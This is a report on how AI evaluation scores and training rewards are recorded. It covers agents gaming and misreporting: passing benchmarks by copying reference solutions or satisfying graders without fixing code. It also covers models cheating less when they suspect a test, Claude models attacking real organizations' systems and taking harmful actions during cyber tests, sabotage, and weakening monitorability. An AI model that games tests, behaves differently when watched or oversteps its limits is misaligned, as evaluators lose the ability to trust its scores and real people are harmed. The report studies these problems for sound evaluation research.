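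Dubois and colleagues had a language model sort transcripts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In a partial refusal, the model objects at some point but still makes real progress. In an indirect refusal, it avoids the task without openly refusing. A yes-or-no entry would have missed these differences, and so would a single list of outcomes. A model can refuse at first and solve the task later, so a record needs separate entries for refusal and success. They also removed incomplete runs before the analysis, so their categories don't include crashes.

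Giving up is harder to classify. Some models in the AISI study stopped using their tools after a while, declared a task impossible or asked the user for help. This might reflect safety training, a poor prompt or a lack of ability, and the transcript doesn't always show which.

Scoring crashes and empty outputs as 0 causes the opposite error in tests of safeguards, where the score is often the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. A refusal is the desired result and scores 0, so a model that often crashes or returns nothing will also look safe. The empty outputs in HELM's old records for Pythia would have given it a perfect score on such a test.

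### Passes without doing the task

A score can also be too high because an agent passed without doing the task. The agent may have found the solution online or in files left in the test environment, or satisfied the grader in a way the evaluators hadn't intended. The record then contains a score of 1, just as it would for an honest solution.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a review of its old logs in late 2025. An AI tool searched the transcripts, and people checked each of the few cases in which cheating appeared to have succeeded. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt at each, o3 passed two by reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. On Cybench, the review found that GPT-5 used solutions from the internet three times and o3 once. Unsuccessful attempts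 to cheat were much more common, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

A later review of newer models found far more. Luo, Luu and colleagues examined 3,810 passing transcripts from five agent benchmarks for the data company Scale AI (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). One AI judge read each transcript and a second challenged its verdict. If they disagreed, a different model decided.

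The judges called a pass "unearned" if the agent hadn't solved the task, including when the grader accepted wrong or incomplete work. They called it a violation only if there was also evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. The table gives the results for version 1.0 of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks.

| Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Tasks with a violation |
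|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of the violations involved reference solutions that agents could reach through the code's version history. The violation rate varied a lot between benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These percentages overstate the share of bad passes, because a task counts as a violation if any of the model's passing attempts was one.

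The latest models' low violation rates are encouraging, but part of the drop may not reflect better behavior. A model that stops using a shortcut may fail the task instead, and failed tasks drop out of a comparison of passes. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67% instead of 73%, so this effect explains only a small part of the drop. Luo and colleagues also did not give every model the same access to the network and version history, so part of the difference may come from the setup.

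The evidence that the AI judges were right is fairly weak. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 31. The AI judges matched their labels on all 31, but the other eight were presumably the difficult ones.

Cursor, which makes coding software, measured how much closing such loopholes can change a score. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, scored 91% on SWE-bench Multilingual with a standard harness and 82% with a strict one. A record that omits the harness would repeat the problem of LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores. Records also need the benchmark's version, since *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is meant to be harder to game than version 1.0.

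Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue against those who would count any success, however the agent achieved it. They reason that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may exist only in the test. This is right for an answer copied from the internet, but other cases are less clear. On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular software flaw, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead. The server went down, although this is no evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw.

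Changing the 1 to a 0 would also lose information, because an agent that cheated would look the same as one that failed. It is better to keep the original score and add a label. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, an AI judge gave each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 means the agent took a first step towards an exploit, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work deliberately bypassed the checks. Reducing this scale to a yes or no would lose the distinction between an agent that only looked for a loophole and one that used it.

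Labelling a result as a refusal, crash or false pass requires the evaluator to keep more than the score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to check passes that a benchmark has already recorded, but the method requires the saved transcript, the grading code and repeated runs. If a repository stores only a score of 1, nobody can tell later whether the agent actually completed the task.

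### The case for a fixed denominator

A good argument for counting every task and giving 0 for anything short of a pass is that evaluators who can leave out tasks that "didn't work" can also leave out tasks that make a model look bad. A developer whose model got 40 tasks right and 60 wrong could blame 15 of the wrong answers on the servers and report 47% instead of 40%. If every task counts, the score is 40% whatever the developer blames for the failures.

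A fixed denominator also makes the score harder for an agent to game. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, a step scores zero if the build fails or fewer tests run than the task requires. Otherwise an agent could pass by keeping the tests from running.

Excluding tasks can change a score considerably, as it did on tau-Bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and database errors. They tested 13 agents and measured how reliably each could solve the same task five times in a row. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

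By these figures, the agents averaged only 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Broken tasks would explain such a low score, but the hardest half of a sound benchmark could produce a similar one. The team also developed its criteria partly by looking at tasks that almost every agent had failed. Still, its AI judges didn't see whether an attempt had passed, the researchers checked the questions by hand, and another group had independently found many of the same errors. The exclusions are probably justified, but a reader who saw only the 40.0% figure couldn't judge whether they were.

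An evaluator can use a fixed denominator and still keep the categories. For example, they can report 40 out of 100 as the main result and add that the model got 20 wrong, refused 25 and crashed on 15. Readers who think the crashes were the evaluator's fault can exclude them and calculate 40 out of 85, or 47%.

The cause of a crash may still be uncertain. A container can crash because the evaluator's equipment failed or because the model wrote a program that used up all the memory, and Inspect may record both as errors. Repeating the crashed tasks doesn't fully solve this, since a retry can rerun the model's work as well as the scoring, giving the model a second chance. But if evaluators have to publish crash and retry counts, a developer who relabels wrong answers as crashes will have an unusually high crash rate that others can compare with the rates for similar models.

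## Keeping the conditions of the test with the score

Even an accurate score, with every refusal and crash labelled, means little without the conditions of the test. An agent that solves 40 of 100 hacking challenges in ten minutes each is more alarming than one that needs ten hours for each. Converting medical records from FHIR to OMOP loses similar details, such as the device and method used for a measurement.

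### Conditions that change what a score means

| Condition | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes rare outputs more likely, which matters if evaluators count any success in many attempts. |
| Prompt | The instructions may ask for a certain answer format or tell the model to keep trying. |
| Tools and agent software | An agent without a browser can't look anything up. |
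| Time and token limits | The agent may run out before it finishes. |
| Serving platform | The same model can give different outputs through different providers. |
| Safeguards | A filter may block a request that the model would have answered. |
| Elicitation | Evaluators who spend weeks on prompts and tools may draw out abilities that a quick test misses. |
| Evaluator | A developer has a reason to choose favourable settings. |

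Most test conditions fit into a field or two, but elicitation does not. There is no standard unit for how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed, and a count of working days would be a poor measure of how well they used the time. Yet a low score on a dangerous task is weak evidence that the model can't do it if the evaluators tried only one prompt.

The evaluator's identity is harder to record than it looks. To identify the evaluator, Every Eval Ever has one value for the model's developer, one for an independent party and one, "self", for the people who contributed the record. Under Batzner and colleagues' definition, a reader can't tell from "self" whether those people work for the developer.

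### Agent software, cost and limits

Some agent results in Every Eval Ever include costs and running times, and Batzner and colleagues used them to compare scaffolds. On CocoaBench, a benchmark for digital assistants, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex cost less and was faster on average. A table listing only accuracy would show the two scaffolds as tied, though Codex might well have scored higher if the evaluators had set a tight spending limit.

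The second comparison used CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Code was cheaper than the CORE-Agent scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. But switching to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one model and lowered that of the other, so correcting for the scaffold with an average effect would give the wrong result for both. These few pairings of scaffold and model can't show how large the effect usually is. Together with the differences of up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, however, they make it hard to defend publishing an agent's score without naming its scaffold.

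Limits on time and tokens should matter at least as much, because they can stop an agent in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks, gives wrong answers on 30, and runs out of tokens on the other 40. Its score is 30%. With a higher token limit and the same 30 wrong answers, it could score anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Medical researchers have a standard way to handle this. If a patient leaves a five-year study alive after two years, they treat the case as "censored", counting the patient as alive for two years without assuming that the patient survived or died in the other three. Evaluators could do the same with agents if they kept the limit and marked the tasks that reached it. In a test of dangerous capability, 30 failures and 40 unfinished attempts are much less reassuring than 70 failures.

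### How much of this information survives

Batzner and colleagues counted how often the records in Every Eval Ever include various details.

| Field | Average share of rows with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Serving platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
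| Number of model parameters | 3% |

These averages give each of the 31 source formats equal weight, however many rows it contributed, so they can differ greatly from averages over rows. For example, if one format has 900 rows without a temperature and another has 100 rows with one, the average over formats is 50%, but only 10% of the rows have a temperature.

The figures for the serving platform differ in the same way. Its average is 27%, but the platform is unknown or missing in 98% of all rows, so the formats with the most rows must seldom record it. The average is a better guide to how many formats routinely record the platform, but the 98% is more relevant to anyone who downloads the repository to study platforms.

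Reuel and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a reader has the minimum information needed to run a test again. For every test they looked for the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agent tests they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. They counted combinations of model, benchmark and metric, which were about half as numerous as the reported results. Of these combinations, 95.6% lacked the maximum output length and 93.9% lacked the temperature.

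Several of the headline figures from the two projects sound alike but have different denominators.

| Finding | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 27% name the platform | Rows, averaged over 31 formats with equal weight |
| 98% don't name the platform | All rows in Every Eval Ever |
| 96.5% lack at least one field needed for a re-run | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| 100% lack the evaluation plan and the limits | The combinations that involve agent tests |
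| Developers fill in 0.0% of the basic re-run fields, outsiders 16.6% | Average over 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported |
| 7.2% have scores that differ by more than the 5% threshold | About 900 pairs of model and benchmark reported by more than one party |
| 52% have scores that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 181 groups in which several organizations reported the same metric |

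The last two rows could suggest opposite conclusions. The 7.2% probably includes many pairs in which the parties used different metrics, so there was nothing to compare. If so, the 52% (94 of the 181 groups) is the better estimate of how often organizations disagree when they report the same thing. The 181 groups are still a small and unusual sample, because hardly any results are reported by more than one organization.

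The re-run audit is lenient in that it doesn't check for the random seed or the hardware, so even the 3.5% of combinations that pass may be impossible to reproduce exactly. It is also harsh, because it treats every missing field alike. A missing temperature may matter little for a multiple-choice test, judging by Epoch AI's results on GPQA-Diamond, but it matters much more for attack success rates over many attempts, which rose with temperature in the Llama 2 experiments.

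Missing limits are the more serious gap. Without them, nobody can use the collection to study how computing budgets affect agents, or tell whether one agent beat another because it had longer to work. Agent benchmarks also have the largest share of results that only the developer has reported (15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks), so readers who lack these details are also the least likely to find a second result to check against.

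### Missing at the source or lost in conversion

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to what people publish, and expect any platform using the same sources to have them too. This is convincing for most results, since a converter cannot supply a setting that a paper left out.

The agent results are less conclusive. A field could be empty in every case because nobody published the information, or because none of the programs that built the records ever wrote to that field. An audit that checks only the named field would presumably also count a time limit as missing if it was in one of Every Eval Ever's free-form slots.

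A blank field can have at least four causes, and a different person has to fix each one.

| Why the field is blank | Who could fill it |
|---|---|
| The evaluators never recorded the setting | Nobody, unless someone repeats the test |
| They recorded it but didn't publish it | The evaluators |
| They published it, but the converter skipped it | The people who maintain the converter |
| The converter put it in a free-form slot | An analyst who knows where to look |

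Fill rates can't separate these causes. Someone would have to take a sample of blank records and read the original documents.

How fairly a blank field reflects on the publisher also depends on why it is blank. The EvalEval Coalition says that Evaluation Cards treats an absent field as "a claim not made". That description fits a setting the evaluators did not disclose. If the converter skipped the setting, however, the publisher did make the claim, and readers will wrongly blame the publisher for the omission.

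The comparison between developers and outside evaluators needs the same caution. The developers' average is exactly 0.0%, so readers of their scores lack the settings, whatever the reason. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, but so may the type of document. Outside evaluators often use a harness that logs the temperature automatically, while developers tend to announce results in papers and blog posts, where someone has to decide to include it.

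### Safeguards on, off or partly removed

The same model can be available under different names with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A hacking score for Mythos 5.2 is therefore evidence about what the model can do, while one for Fable 5.2 is evidence about what an ordinary customer could get it to do. A converter that merged the names would mix up these two kinds of evidence. If it kept the names separate but didn't record that they share a model, a reader might think Fable's model was worse at hacking.

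A single product name can also cover several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that customers' requests pass through. In these tests, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. This result helps readers judge what would happen if the safeguards failed, but it probably overstates how often a malicious customer would succeed. For a test of planning covert influence campaigns, the company used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals would interfere less with measuring ability. If a repository files all of these results under "Claude Opus 5.5" and has only a yes-or-no field for safeguards, readers can't tell the model tested without safeguards from the helpful-only variant.

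A field describing the test conditions can be false even when it is completed carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A converter that accurately copied this condition from the instructions would still have recorded "no internet access."

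Transcripts made it possible to find the mistake. Without them, the only evidence about internet access would have been what the evaluators had intended. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

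Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That rate is alarming, but it applies to those conditions. If a shared table listed only "21% unsafe actions", the figure would be a very poor estimate of how the model behaves when it edits a spreadsheet.

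### Whether the model suspected a test

Evaluators also need to know whether the model recognized that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Formats mostly don't record this yet. The published description of Every Eval Ever mentions no field for it. The reporting framework behind Evaluation Cards has a heading for "contamination, gaming & awareness", but Reuel and colleagues turned only part of that framework into fields, and their re-run check doesn't include it.

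The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of a behaviour audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

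Storing the 43% as the share of transcripts in which the model recognized a test would change its meaning. A score of 6 or more requires evidence that awareness of the test shaped a particular choice. A model that clearly recognized the test but behaved as it would have anyway should score no higher than 5, so the model may have recognized the test more than 43% of the time. The figure also doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is cheema's main complaint, and it's fair, because nobody can adjust a rate of bad behaviour for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

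*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It describes an experiment using a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that amounts to cheating. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
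|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

To see what this does to a published score, suppose that a model cheats in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of runs, the overall rate is:

cheating rate = *s* × 7% + (1 − *s*) × 34%

If the model suspects a test in 90% of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 10%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary work, its users will experience a rate of about 31%. With Fable 5.1's figures, the same difference in suspicion would change the rate only from 53% to 57%. A measured rate of 10% is therefore good news if the model never suspected a test, but nearly uninformative if it almost always did and nobody knows how it behaves otherwise.

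The experiment was small, with only one environment, and peralice chose the added line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier work. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working it out. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, and if so, its rate when it suspected nothing would be above 34%. Some other evidence supports the finding, though. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of honeypots, yet it exploited a flaw in an ordinary-looking programming task, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. This is what one would expect if Fable 5.2 had improved mostly on recognizable traps.

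Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Similarly, some patients' blood pressure rises because a doctor is measuring it.

Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what it was testing changed success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective. A yes-or-no field for suspicion would not record what a model thought was being tested, and a model that thinks it is taking a coding test may behave differently from one that thinks somebody is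 checking its honesty. The two experiments may even agree, since the line that peralice added arguably revealed the objective as well as the fact that it was a test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking incident, but disagree about why newer models did better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have noticed they were being tested. If the results recorded whether the model suspected a test in each run, outsiders could compare those runs with the others. This comparison wouldn't settle the dispute, because runs that make a model suspicious may also differ in other ways.

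Evaluators also should not use such a note to excuse bad results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for severe actions, because a model that wrongly concludes that its victims are fictional is still dangerous. But OpenAI's results suggest that evaluations can also overstate how often milder failures happen in daily use.

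A field for whether the model recognized the test is hard to fill in reliably. An evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Looking for recognition in the model's internal states requires access that outside evaluators often don't have. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's propensity to tell evaluations from real use and its ability to do so. A result for one shouldn't be recorded in a field for the other.

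The written evidence may also be getting worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. An entry of "no" should therefore mean only that the evaluators looked for evaluation awareness and found no sign of it, and it needs a note of how they looked. If they didn't look, the field should be blank.

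For now, the conditions of a test mostly appear in prose. In one set of sabotage tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. It also warned about evaluation awareness and the limited number of scenarios. A converter that read only the results table would keep Opus 4.7's good score and drop the warning.

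## Standardizing rewards across training environments

Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Correcting the published table fixes a conversion error in an evaluation score, but an error in a reward is harder to fix because the model has already learned from it. The surest remedy is to train the model again.

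### One interface for many environments

Developers often train a model on several environments together. An environment combines a set of tasks, the software in which the model acts and the code that calculates the reward. For example, *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to repair code, work in a terminal, automate office work and develop software features. If each environment reported rewards differently, the developers would need separate code to read each one.

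According to *Rubrics*, Hugging Face's guide to an interface called OpenEnv, every environment author wrote their own reward function before OpenEnv standardized its reward code, so reusing part of one meant copying and pasting it. There was also no consistent way to find out which criterion had caused a low reward.

Several interfaces now exist, and they differ in how much they return besides the reward.

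| Interface | What it returns about an attempt |
|---|---|
| OpenEnv | reward, done and metadata, along with what the model can observe |
| Verifiers (v0 format) | reward, metrics, is_completed, is_truncated, and optionally error and stop_condition |
| NeMo Gym | reward, reward_components, and one numeric field per objective |
| Harbor | One number in reward.txt, or several named numbers in reward.json |

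According to Hugging Face's *Core API*, an OpenEnv environment can leave the reward empty when there is none. Verifiers, a library from Prime Intellect, also allows an empty reward while an attempt is in progress, but its saved output requires a number. A crashed attempt must therefore be saved with a number as its reward, and that number alone can't be used to distinguish the crash from a bad answer. The error and stop_condition fields can preserve the difference for programs that check them.

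NeMo Gym, from the chip company NVIDIA, keeps the most detail about the reward. In the guide *Multi-Reward Verification*, a model has to call a weather tool, and the grader separately scores whether the call is correct, whether its arguments are well formed and whether the model wrote any extra text. The environment returns the sum of the three scores as the reward and the individual scores in reward_components. It also repeats those scores as separate fields, because the program that calculates averages doesn't process the values inside reward_components. The guide also warns that the basic request format silently drops undeclared fields, which in this example would include the correct answer.

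Harbor, a framework for agent tasks, reads reward.json only if it doesn't find reward.txt. If a test script writes both files, Harbor will presumably not read the named parts of the reward in reward.json.

### Why trainers rescale rewards

Suppose a model trains on a coding environment that gives rewards of 0 or 1 and a game that gives rewards of up to 1,000. In the simplest methods, the size of an update is proportional to the reward, so the game would dominate and the model would learn almost nothing about coding. A single learning rate would not suit both environments either, because a rate high enough for the coding rewards would cause huge, unstable updates from the game. Putting the rewards on a similar scale solves both problems, which is a strong reason to normalize them in some way.

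The same imbalance can occur within one environment when a trainer adds up several rewards. *Decomposer*, a 2026 project that trains models to turn music into programs, notes that the most variable rewards can dominate the total even if the designer gave the others substantial weight.

Another way to balance environments, besides rescaling, is to put a fixed number of tasks of each kind into every update, as Zhang and colleagues did. When they alternated between kinds of task instead, the model began to misuse its tools and its rewards collapsed. With the fixed mixture and a new way of choosing tasks, their training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 43.6 to 60.1. Fixed quotas control how many attempts come from each environment but not how large the rewards are, so they would not be enough for the coding task and the game above.

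### Clipping in Atari games

In 2013, DeepMind made a well-known but crude early attempt to put rewards on one scale. It was training a program to play Atari games, whose scores differ enormously in size, and wanted to use the same training settings for every game. It therefore replaced each positive reward with 1 and each negative reward with −1.

Clipping rewards, so that 1 and 100 both become 1, worked well enough for a program to learn many games, but it changes what the program is trained to do. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and the first ghost 200. After clipping, each is worth 1, so three pellets are worth three times as much as the ghost, although in the real game they are worth less than a sixth as much. An agent trained this way has little incentive to chase ghosts, and no later step can recover the difference between the two rewards from their clipped values.

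DeepMind researchers proposed a better method, PopArt, in 2016, and Hessel and colleagues extended it in 2019 to an agent that learns many games at once. The agent's network predicts the total reward still to come. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of these totals for each game, and trains the network on the normalized value:

normalized total = (total − mean) ÷ standard deviation

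Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the game's own points stay the same. A ghost is still worth twenty pellets, but no game produces updates hundreds of times larger than another's. Zhang and colleagues cite PopArt as one of the foundations of their work on mixed tasks. The environment can also go on reporting the original points, which helps with record keeping.

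Clipping is easy to reintroduce by accident. In an example from Hugging Face's guide to OpenEnv, a language model rates the clarity of an explanation from 0 to 10. According to a code comment, a setting called "normalize" then "clamps" the rating to between 0 and 1. If so, every rating from 1 to 10 becomes 1, and a barely intelligible explanation gets the same reward as a perfect one. Dividing the ratings by 10 would give the same range and preserve the differences between them.

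### Reward models trained on preferences

For qualities such as helpfulness, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people prefer. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

probability that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. If they score 102 and 101, it is still 73%. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, the reward model would fit the training data equally well if it added 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracted 7 from the score of every answer to another.

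A raw score therefore can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt. A medical answer that scores 5 may be worse than a coding answer that scores 2. The constants probably don't vary wildly between prompts, because a single network scores all the prompts and will tend to give similar prompts similar constants, but the preference data doesn't constrain them.

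The constants do no harm if the training program compares answers only within a prompt, but they cause errors when someone applies one threshold across prompts. A rule that keeps every answer with a score above 4 would keep bad answers to some prompts and throw away good answers to others. Comparing a model's average reward on two different sets of prompts has the same flaw. Developers can avoid it by storing each answer's score minus the score of a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the constant.

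### Normalizing within a group

Many current training programs use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, the combination of GRPO and automatic graders now underpins most open reasoning models. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the program calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

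The program makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A game that gives a reward of 1,000 and a coding task that gives a reward of 1 therefore end up on the same scale without anyone choosing a conversion.

Standardizing also removes information about the size of a difference. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the other does something unsafe. The unsafe attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 whether the designer set the penalty at −1 or −100. Standardizing can also exaggerate small differences. If two attempts earn 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, the same as if one had failed completely and the other had succeeded, even if the gap is only noise in the grader.

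Standardizing loses more information when the reward is a sum of several objectives. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts per group and two objectives, each worth 0 or 1. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in one group, where the better attempt met one objective, and 0 and 2 in another, where it met both. Standardizing gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups.

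Their alternative, GDPO, normalizes each objective separately, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. Before that last step, the attempt that met one objective gets +0.71 and the attempt that met both gets +1.41. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate these two cases, but when the team tried this on a tool-calling task, the trained model never used the required format.

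GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the team's tests. The tool-calling figures are averages of five training runs. In the mathematics tests, the team also rewarded answers that stayed under 4,000 tokens.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool-calling accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
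| Qwen2.5 3B, correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, accuracy on AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME answers over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and the models are small. On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter and slightly less accurate than before training, so GDPO mainly reduced the accuracy lost to the length limit.

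### Correct but unsafe, or safe but wrong

A safety reward shows the problem clearly, although none of these tests included one. If an answer earns 1 for being correct and 1 for being safe, a correct but unsafe answer has the same total as a safe but wrong one, so GRPO treats them the same.

GDPO sometimes can. The table shows two groups of four answers, each with one that is both correct and safe and three that are either unsafe or wrong. The GDPO figures are from before the final rescaling, which doesn't change their order.

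| Group | Answer | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe, two wrong | Correct but unsafe | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| One unsafe, two wrong | Safe but wrong | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Two unsafe, one wrong | Correct but unsafe | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Two unsafe, one wrong | Safe but wrong | −0.50 | −0.63 |

GDPO penalizes the rarer failure in a group more heavily. This is worrying for safety, because when unsafe answers outnumber wrong ones, an unsafe answer gets a milder penalty than a wrong one.

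If every answer in a group meets exactly one of the two objectives, GDPO with equal weights doesn't separate them. The normalized rewards for the two objectives are exact opposites, so they add up to zero for every answer. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who say that GDPO would separate the answers in a group of three where two meet one objective and the third meets the other.

Changing the weights may not help much either. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the length limit. Making one reward conditional on the other worked better. When short answers earned the length reward only if they were correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of answers now exceeded the limit.

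A designer could similarly count correctness only when the answer is safe. A correct but unsafe answer would then earn 0, a safe but wrong one 1, and a safe and correct one 2. OpenEnv has a component called Gate that could enforce such a rule. But a model can easily earn the 1 by refusing everything, and in the mathematics tests the models learned the easier reward first, at the expense of correctness. Whichever condition the designer picks, a log that contains only the total won't show which objective the model is learning.

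### Timeouts and crashes scored as zero

As with evaluation scores, a reward of 0 can mean that the model failed or that something else did. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Four pass, two fail and two time out because a server was slow. In training, giving the timeouts a reward of 0 also changes the advantages of the other six attempts in the group.

| Treatment of the timeouts | Passes | Failures | Timeouts |
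|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score them as 0, normalize, then leave them out of the update | +1 | −1 | None |
| Leave them out before normalizing | +0.71 | −1.41 | None |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of attempts, while Liu and colleagues' figures use the one that divides by one less. With their version, the first row would be +0.94 and −0.94 and the last +0.65 and −1.29, so the record needs to note which version was used.

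In the first row, the model learns to avoid whatever it was doing when the server slowed down, which may have been correct. The middle row prevents this, but the false zeros still distort the mean and standard deviation. For this reason, *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents to use simulated apps, recommends leaving out server failures before normalizing.

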